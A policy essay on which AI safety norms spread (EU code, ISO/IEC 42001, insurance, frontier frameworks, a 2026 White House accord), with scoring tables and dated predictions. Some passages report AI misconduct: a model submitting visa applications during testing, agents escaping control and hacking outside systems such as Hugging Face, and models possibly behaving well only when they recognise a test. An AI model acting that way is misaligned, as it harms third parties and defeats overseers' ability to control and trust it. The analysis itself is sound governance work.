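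The Bank Service Company Act also lets federal agencies directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks, such as processing payments. Since 2022 these companies have had to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer incident that seriously disrupts service for four hours or more. An AI firm that processes a bank's payments could fall under both rules. A developer that only licenses a general-purpose model to a software firm is harder to fit under either, and for now it is more likely to deal with a bank's purchasing department than with an examiner.

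## Could the default come from abroad, from insurers or from the AI companies?

Frontier developers have already set part of their own default. They were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, and the European Union has since made much the same practice enforceable by a regulator that can issue fines. Ordinary companies are more likely to take their default from a private certificate that customers can ask for. Insurers have mostly tried to avoid paying for AI losses, not to tell companies how to prevent them.

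### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The general-purpose AI code of practice explains how developers can meet the first set. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before those rules took effect. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

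Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply, and has to convince the Commission in some other way that it does.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. For each model, it has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people. It tests the model, normally with independent outside evaluators, and compares the results with risk levels it set in advance. If the risk is too high by its own criteria, the developer has to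 add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report on all this before release.

Signatories also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A developer that already reports to New York within 72 hours would have to report faster only for the infrastructure disruptions.

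Developers choose their own risk thresholds under both the code and California's SB 53, but under the code they have to defend their choice to an office that can demand information and test the model.

| Company | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
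| Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The French developer Mistral signed the code, but no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Americans benefit somewhat from the code because its tests cover the same models they use. But a company can release a model later in Europe, or not at all, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. American customers also can't read most of what the developers send to the AI Office. The code therefore affects how the developers work much more than it affects the contracts of companies that buy from them.

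### Europe's late standards

Companies that sell AI for hiring, lending and other high-risk uses need more detail than the AI Act contains. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply it, and a company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The code of practice supplies such detail only for general-purpose models, which were not the main subject of those standards, so a firm that sells software to rank job applicants still lacks it.

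European legislators responded in 2026 by amending the Act. They postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. They also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model, but left the duties of model developers largely unchanged.

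An American vendor of hiring software therefore has another sixteen months before European law can force it to change its product. If the rules had taken effect in August, while NIST was still revising the AI RMF, some vendors would probably have followed them everywhere. NIST now has a good chance of finishing its revision before the rules take effect.

### A certificate that buyers can ask for

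ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation manages AI. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, which it can't do with the AI RMF.

The auditor starts by reading documents, including the certificate's scope (the products and offices it will cover) and a statement of which of the standard's 38 suggested controls the company uses and why it left out the rest. She then interviews staff and samples their records. If the company's policy is to assess each system's effects on people before launch, she might choose five systems and ask to see their assessments. A serious gap delays the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

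The auditor checks how the company manages its models but doesn't test whether the models' answers are right. A certified company could sell a mediocre chatbot if it measured the errors and followed its own procedure for dealing with them.

Amazon's cloud business obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, although no American law required it. Some buyers do ask for the certificate. Microsoft's supplier programme, for example, has called for it from certain suppliers whose services use AI. A certificate is fairly good evidence of a default because an outside auditor has examined the company's records. However, the company pays the auditor and may have limited the certificate to one product. Far fewer organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001 than to ISO 27001, the older security standard, which has tens of thousands of certificates.

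Wider use of ISO/IEC 42001 would not necessarily displace NIST's ideas. NIST offers a table matching the AI RMF to the ISO standard, so a certified company has already done much of the work NIST recommends. European standard-writers have been less willing to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 and have started a separate management standard for the AI Act. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the ISO standard leaves an organisation more room to set its own objectives.

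### What insurers have done

An insurer loses money when a customer is careless, so it has a better reason than most auditors to find out how the customer works. But so far, many insurers have been more interested in excluding AI from their policies. American Banker notes that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses effective from 1 January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability cover. Businesses ordinarily buy this cover against claims for injury or damage to others.

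Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a customer service chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, the fumes injure him, and a court awards him $3 million against the retailer. According to American Banker, vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees, so the vendor would owe the retailer at most $200,000. An insurer that had added the exclusion might owe nothing, leaving the retailer to pay at least $2.8 million. The retailer then has a strong reason to be careful, but the exclusion doesn't specify what precautions to take.

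Insurance that specifically covers AI is more likely to change practice because the insurer has to examine the system before it can set a price. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018. It assesses a model, agrees with the seller on a level of performance, and pays if the model falls short. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

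AIUC and the American accountants' institute (AICPA) now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2 examinations, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that the joint offering includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Her firm sells such audits, so it benefits if they become popular. Still, AIUC's approach is promising because many American purchasing departments already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, and a vendor could add the AI tests to an audit it was going to buy anyway.

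Discounts alone may not persuade companies to change. If a vendor pays $60,000 a year for AI cover and gets 15 per cent off for having its agent independently tested, it saves $9,000. It won't pay $40,000 for the test to save that much. But if no insurer will cover an untested agent, and a customer with a $500,000 contract insists on cover, the vendor will probably pay for the test.

Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore wrote in 2020 that competition for customers limited what insurers could demand, since an applicant who disliked one insurer's questions could go to another. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not yet delivered the security improvements its supporters expected. Insurers became stricter as ransomware losses mounted, and many began to refuse or restrict coverage for companies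 without multifactor login.

That change depended on expensive claims and a well-understood control that insurers could ask about in one line of a form. AI insurers have a short record of claims, and no single control protects a chatbot the way multifactor login protects an email account. Exclusions and new products show that insurers take AI losses seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that customers have changed their practices.

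### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Anthropic published the first well-known frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. A framework mostly consists of conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will protect the model's weights better and block dangerous requests before it releases the model.

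No developer has authority over its competitors, so each new framework meant the practice had spread beyond its originator's control. The developers' own practice has spread further in this way than anything from the Pentagon or the bank regulators. The EU's code and SB 53 later used the same basic document.

The weakness is that a company can change its own promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision.

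Anthropic loosened a more important commitment in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that unconditional promise, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

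That argument may well be right. A pause by one company does little for safety if its customers buy from a competitor. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and customers who relied on the promise had no way to enforce it. The new reports give outsiders more to read, but Anthropic still decides what the underlying policy requires. SB 53 now requires large developers to explain such changes publicly but does not prevent them from making the changes.

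### The White House accord

Six companies made a joint commitment on 29 September 2026, when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord came from inside the industry. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

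The accord was about a page long and had no dates or penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four layers of control. The companies added deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
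|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from breaking into other systems | Publish a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
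| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and oversee the fixes | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In September, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is close to what many people expected NIST to do.

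The task force that follows up on the accord draws many of its members from the government's other rule-making bodies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and that incident led to the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents.

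Although the accord has no penalties, Ferguson's role could still matter. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so over broken promises about privacy and security. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC might have a case. The FTC would find it harder to sue a company that hired an auditor but gave it very little to examine.

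### Can the companies police themselves?

Speed is the best argument for self-policing. The signatories are due to have auditors three months after the accord, while NIST is still revising the AI RMF and Europe has postponed much of its AI law. Developers also know their unreleased models better than any regulator does. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did the day before the accord when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

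On the day of the signing, however, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team like the one the accord describes would help only if executives had to act on what it found. JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked that influence over executives before the London Whale losses.

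The accord addresses this by sending the findings to independent directors, which should work better at some companies than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so a committee that wanted to stop a launch would be opposing the person who can replace its members.

The accord is also weak on the choice of auditor. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. The signatories could adopt SR 11-7's conditions for effective challenge at almost no cost.

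Some critics think better auditing would still not be enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The signatories themselves wrote that it may make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". In June OpenAI's Chris Lehane had told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions", but one chief executive drafted the signatories' text in a week.

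Pascal is right that the accord leaves the race unchanged, since a company that slows down to satisfy its auditor can still lose customers to a competitor with a more lenient auditor. But the accord could make later regulation easier. A future Congress could make outside audits compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks.

There is little sign yet that the accord has spread beyond the companies that signed it. The accounting firm EY has published advice for boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), but EY sells assurance services and would benefit if more boards wanted them. The four layers do not include publishing the auditor's findings, so a hospital chain that buys one of these models could learn that the developer has an auditor but not what the auditor looked at. The hospital chain would still need another document to attach to its contract.

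## Which safety norms spread, and which do not?

Safety practices tend to spread if they are inexpensive and outsiders can check them, but mostly don't if they are expensive or restrict the buyer. If this pattern holds for AI, inventories, documentation, reporting deadlines and basic protection of model weights will probably become ordinary practice within a few years, but human approval of an AI system's actions and limits on its use probably won't. Only a few past cases support this forecast, so it needs specific dates and outcomes that could prove it wrong.

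### Six properties of a norm that spreads

The histories of military, state and bank rules suggest six properties that help a norm spread:

- **An outsider can check it.** An examiner can see whether a bank has a list of its models, but can't easily see whether anyone listens to its model reviewers.
- **Money or a licence depends on it.** A company that ignores the norm may lose a contract, a merger or a lawsuit.
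- **It passes to suppliers.** A company can't comply unless the firms it buys from do something too.
- **It is cheap for what it protects.**
- **It does not limit what the buyer may do.**
- **More than one authority asks for it.**

In the table, a norm gets 1 for a property it clearly had, ½ for one it partly had and 0 for one it lacked. The scores describe each norm's early years, since otherwise a norm would score well on the last property just because it had already spread.

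| Norm | Check | Money | Suppliers | Cheap | Buyer free | Several ask | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Common in contracts, state rules and insurance |
| Inventory of bank models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | "Common industry practice" by 2026 |
| Orange Book class C2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Standard in commercial operating systems |
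| Breach notification | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Law in every state |
| Outside CMMC certification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Suspended before most firms needed it |
| All 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3½ | Mostly defence work, with poor compliance |
| Effective challenge of bank models | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Common on paper, uneven in practice |
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ | Widely cited, practice unknown |
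| Orange Book class B2 and above | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | Rare |
| New York City's bias audits | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | Few visible on employers' websites |

Every norm that became common practice scored at least 4 and had no zero for checking or cost. CMMC certification also scored 4, but the Pentagon suspended it, mainly because of its cost. The Cybersecurity Framework was cheap and popular but scored zero for checking.

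This pattern is a weak basis for prediction. With six properties and only ten norms, it is easy to find a threshold that fits, especially when the outcomes are already known. C2 and breach notification are exactly at the threshold, so taking half a point from either would break the pattern. The table also leaves out norms that failed so early that few people remember them.

### A test on two software norms

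Two norms from outside the table offer a partial test. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, including those the maker took from other companies or from free public code. Its value became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component of a huge number of products. Companies with SBOMs could search them for Log4j, while others had to ask each supplier or examine the software themselves.

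A secure-development attestation is a form on which a software maker states that it follows certain practices, such as protecting the computers it uses to build its products and checking its code for known flaws. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity led to both attestations and software bills of materials (SBOMs) becoming norms. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to collect attestations from software makers and allowed agencies to ask for SBOMs too. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, finished the attestation form in March 2024.

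| Property in 2021–22 | SBOM | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Check | ½: a buyer can scan the product, but can't easily tell what the list omits | 0: the maker vouches for itself |
| Money | ½: agencies could ask for one | 1: agencies needed one to use the software |
| Suppliers | 1: a full list needs suppliers' lists | 0: the makers of components did not have to sign |
| Cheap | ½: software can produce a list, but a complete one is difficult | 1: one form |
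| Buyer free | 1 | 1 |
| Several ask | ½: the White House, and the drug regulator for medical devices | 0: only the White House |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

By the same threshold, SBOMs should have spread and attestations should not have.

The requirement for secure software attestations failed when OMB's director withdrew it on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own policy. OMB also faulted the earlier policy for ignoring insecure hardware, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, but Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies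 that sell to the government. Private buyers don't seem to have adopted the form on their own.

Vought's memo left SBOMs optional too, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, requires one for every digital product on the EU market. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Of those that answered, 43 per cent said the act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools, and 29 per cent said it had a moderate influence. In July 2026, six months after Vought's memo, CISA published a longer list of what an SBOM should contain, with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies as partners. The contrast is the best evidence for the sixth property, because the memo removed White House pressure from both norms and only the one backed by another authority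 kept growing.

How far SBOMs have spread depends on what counts as adoption:

| Organisations in ENISA's survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Have started using SBOMs | 78% |
| Have adopted them broadly or fully | 34% |
| Require them in supplier contracts | 10% |
| Have closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them | 7% |
| Always receive one with off-the-shelf software | 2% |

The prediction for SBOMs was only half right. Many companies produce the lists, but few demand them from suppliers or make full use of them. ENISA also found that 39 per cent of respondents never receive an SBOM with off-the-shelf software, and another 39 per cent rarely do. ENISA's survey probably overstates adoption among ordinary American firms, because more than 80 per cent of respondents were companies that the EU act directly affects and only 13 per cent were North American.

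Adoption of software bills of materials (SBOMs) has also grown more slowly than the industry expected. BetaNews' *Having a software bill of materials is essential to quality and security* reports a Linux Foundation survey of more than 400 organisations in which 47 per cent produced or used SBOMs and 78 per cent expected to do so in 2022. Three years later ENISA put the figure at 78 per cent, but more than half of those organisations were still running pilots or had adopted SBOMs only to a limited extent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different groups.

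A list of software components can look complete when it isn't. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers AI software and says the list's author should explicitly identify unknown information. But TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the guidance increased the number of data fields from seven to 17 without providing a way to detect omissions.

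### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists have studied for decades why one government copies another's laws. Their work supports some of the six properties and adds party politics, which the table omits.

Makse and Volden's *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (2011) followed 27 criminal justice policies across the states from 1973 to 2002. How likely a state was to adopt a policy depended partly on the policy's advantage over what it replaced, its complexity and its fit with past practice. The first two are close to one of the six properties, "cheap for what it protects". Fit with past practice is not one of the six, but it probably helped NIST's Cybersecurity Framework spread, because companies could match the framework to standards they already followed.

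Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) examined antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and responded to coercion by their state governments. Imitation had a shorter-lived effect than the other three. Larger cities imitated less and were better at learning from others.

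None of these mechanisms guarantees that a good rule wins. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies spread and bad ones disappear only when governments can observe experiments, have time to learn from them, and have policymakers with the expertise and incentives to do so. Frontier AI laws do poorly on the first two conditions. New York's governor agreed to California's wording in December 2025, before California's law had taken effect and anyone could see whether it worked. California also keeps developers' incident reports confidential, which makes the law's results harder to observe. New York did better on expertise because it gave oversight to an experienced financial regulator.

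The strongest recent evidence suggests that policies now spread between states along party lines. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) analysed 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until about 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states already had it. Since then, the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. The pattern remains after accounting for voters' opinions and migration between states. In the last two decades, but not earlier, states that moved from divided to one-party control also became more likely to pass laws that the party favoured.

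The paper presents these findings mostly as descriptions, not as proof of cause. But it includes a persuasive example, the expansion of the Medicaid health programme under the Affordable Care Act. Democratic states adopted the expansion first, even though a larger share of people in Republican states would have benefited and the federal government paid nearly all the cost.

The pattern fits frontier AI so far. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois. Democrats controlled all three. If party control explains the pattern, further laws should come from Democratic states, and one from a Republican-controlled state would be good evidence against that explanation.

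### Scoring ten AI norms

The same scoring can be applied to AI norms as they stood in December 2026.

| AI norm | Check | Money | Suppliers | Cheap | Buyer free | Several ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| System inventories | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Incident reporting deadlines | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ |
| Security of model weights | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
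| Independent validation | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Bias testing | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 3 |
| Tests for misalignment | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 2½ |
| Human approval of consequential actions | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Limits on use | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |

**Documentation** has spread furthest because so many buyers and regulators, including Colorado, California and federal purchasing offices, want similar documents. California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model that includes its intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum contents for a software bill of materials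 (SBOM) for AI. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) finds that bills of materials have already spread to AI models and datasets.

**Inventories** have support from bank regulators, insurance regulators and NIST. Federal agencies also have to list their own uses of AI, and they reported more than 1,700 in 2024. The best sign that inventories will last is Vought's memo, which dropped the attestation requirement but kept agencies' duty to maintain a complete inventory of software and hardware. An inventory costs little, and an organisation needs one before it can control anything else about its systems.

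**Deadlines for reporting incidents** are spreading faster than agreement on what counts as an incident. In a 2022 law, Congress set a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the same limit as New York's. CISA expects to issue the final rule implementing that law in September (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*). But California's SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

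A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects stricter treatment anyway gains if its rivals get the same. German carmakers gained in a similar way when they asked for stricter emission rules.

**Weight security** passes the threshold only for basic measures. SB 53, the EU's code and the American defence act all cover the subject. Restricting who can copy the weights is cheap, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence service could require special buildings, vetted staff and slower research. Few customers would pay for that unless the Pentagon required them to.

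**Independent validation** has already failed once to become law. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement and kept the duty to publish a framework. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The six companies that signed the White House accord will probably hire auditors as they promised, because they can afford the audits and choose the terms.

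**Tests for dangerous capabilities** are normal among frontier developers, and regulators in Europe, California and New York ask about them. These tests probably won't spread to many other suppliers. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, for example, has no reason to repeat tests of that model's knowledge of biological weapons.

**Tests for misalignment** check whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. European and state rules cover loss of control of a model, but there is no agreed test for misalignment. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, so a buyer who sees a good result can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak. Developers will therefore publish such tests for some time without a pass mark that others accept.

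The spread of **bias testing** depends heavily on politics. Under California employment rules that took effect in October 2025, evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case. President Trump, by contrast, told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. Colorado dropped its impact assessments a year later. Testing also carries a legal risk for employers, because a bad result can help someone sue. California's rules reduce this deterrent by making it risky not to test.

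**Human approval** has plenty of official support, including from the NSA and its partners, but it removes much of the reason to buy an AI agent. Companies will keep it for rare, expensive decisions and use spending limits and monitoring for the rest. **Limits on use** score lowest because they restrict the buyer directly. The Pentagon, which can easily find another supplier, has rejected them.

### Dated predictions

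Each prediction below has an outcome that an outsider can look up. The chances are rough judgements.

| Norm | Prediction | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | At least three of Workday, Oracle, SAP, iCIMS and Greenhouse publish the description of their hiring tools that Colorado requires, for employers in every state | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
| Inventories | At least 50% more companies mention an inventory of AI systems in annual reports filed in 2027 than in 2026, and most of them are not banks or insurers | 31 December 2027 | 65% |
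| Incident deadlines | At least five states require frontier developers to report incidents | 31 December 2027 | 55% |
| Weight security | The Pentagon proposes or issues a contract clause that covers model weights | 31 December 2028 | 60% |
| Independent validation | At most two of the six companies that signed the White House accord have published an outside auditor's full findings | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
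| Dangerous capabilities | At least four of those six have published cyber and biological test results for a model released in 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
| Bias testing | At most two states require private employers to publish bias audits of hiring software | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
| Misalignment | No American regulator has set a pass mark for a misalignment test | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
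| Human approval | At least one of the four largest American banks offers customers an AI agent that can make payments without approval of each one | 31 December 2027 | 65% |
| Limits on use | No federal purchasing rule gives AI suppliers a right to forbid a lawful government use | 31 December 2027 | 85% |

Anyone can check the prediction about inventories using the Securities and Exchange Commission's free search of company filings. Checking it would also help show whether the norm has spread beyond the regulators' reach, since no one requires retailers to list their AI systems.

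Seven or eight of the ten predictions should come true. If the chances are right and the outcomes are independent, five or fewer would come true only about one time in twelve, so that result would be a good reason to discard the table. But the outcomes aren't fully independent. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could make the predictions on incident deadlines and documentation both fail, and we would learn little about the six properties from those failures.

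Someone who expected little to change would also get several of these predictions right, including those on misalignment, bias testing and limits on use. The predictions about documentation, inventories, incident deadlines, weights and bank payments are harder to get right by luck, so they should count for more.

### Does paperwork spread faster than protection?

The main worry about this forecast is that the norms most likely to spread mostly require documents. This is partly because of the properties used to score them. A document costs little to produce, and an outsider can check that it exists, so a norm that requires one will usually score better than a norm that requires a safer system.

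Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software, are a clear example of records that organisations produce more than they use. In ENISA's survey, 67 per cent of organisations reported a moderate or significant gap between producing SBOMs and using them, and only 5 per cent had purchasing teams that used them. The EU act doesn't require manufacturers to give SBOMs to customers, so a company could comply with an accurate SBOM that nobody reads until an inspector asks for it.

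Vought made the same complaint about attestations, writing that the process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Many defence contractors likewise reported good security scores without having good security. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon suspended its certification plan partly because companies had trouble meeting the standards already in force. SB 53 could also produce compliance without real safety, because it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to a California Legislature analysis.

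Paperwork makes later enforcement possible. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on what the company had written and said. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Without those policies and assurances, Bonta would have had to rely much more on the claim that the testing was a public nuisance.

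The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Each would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $2.5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million misled customers.

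But the case also supports the critics. The written policies didn't protect Hugging Face, though they may help California win in court. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The larger number came out after the state served a subpoena, and Bonta says the company is still withholding details.

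Both sides are partly right. Whether a safety document protects anyone depends mostly on how specific it is and whether anyone with power reads it. "We monitor our agents closely" is hard to disprove, but a company that publishes "An engineer gets an alert within five minutes if a test agent connects to an unapproved address" has to build the alert or risk a lawsuit, because that statement is either true or false. Regulators who want these documents to protect people should therefore ask for specific statements and check a few of them each year.

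California can also decide how much outsiders learn from the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, argues that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state's first incident summary is due in 2027. If it gives a count, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the total for all developers in 2026 will be below the 80 incidents that OpenAI alone admitted to investigators. A higher total would mean that the reporting rule captures more incidents than its narrow definitions suggest.
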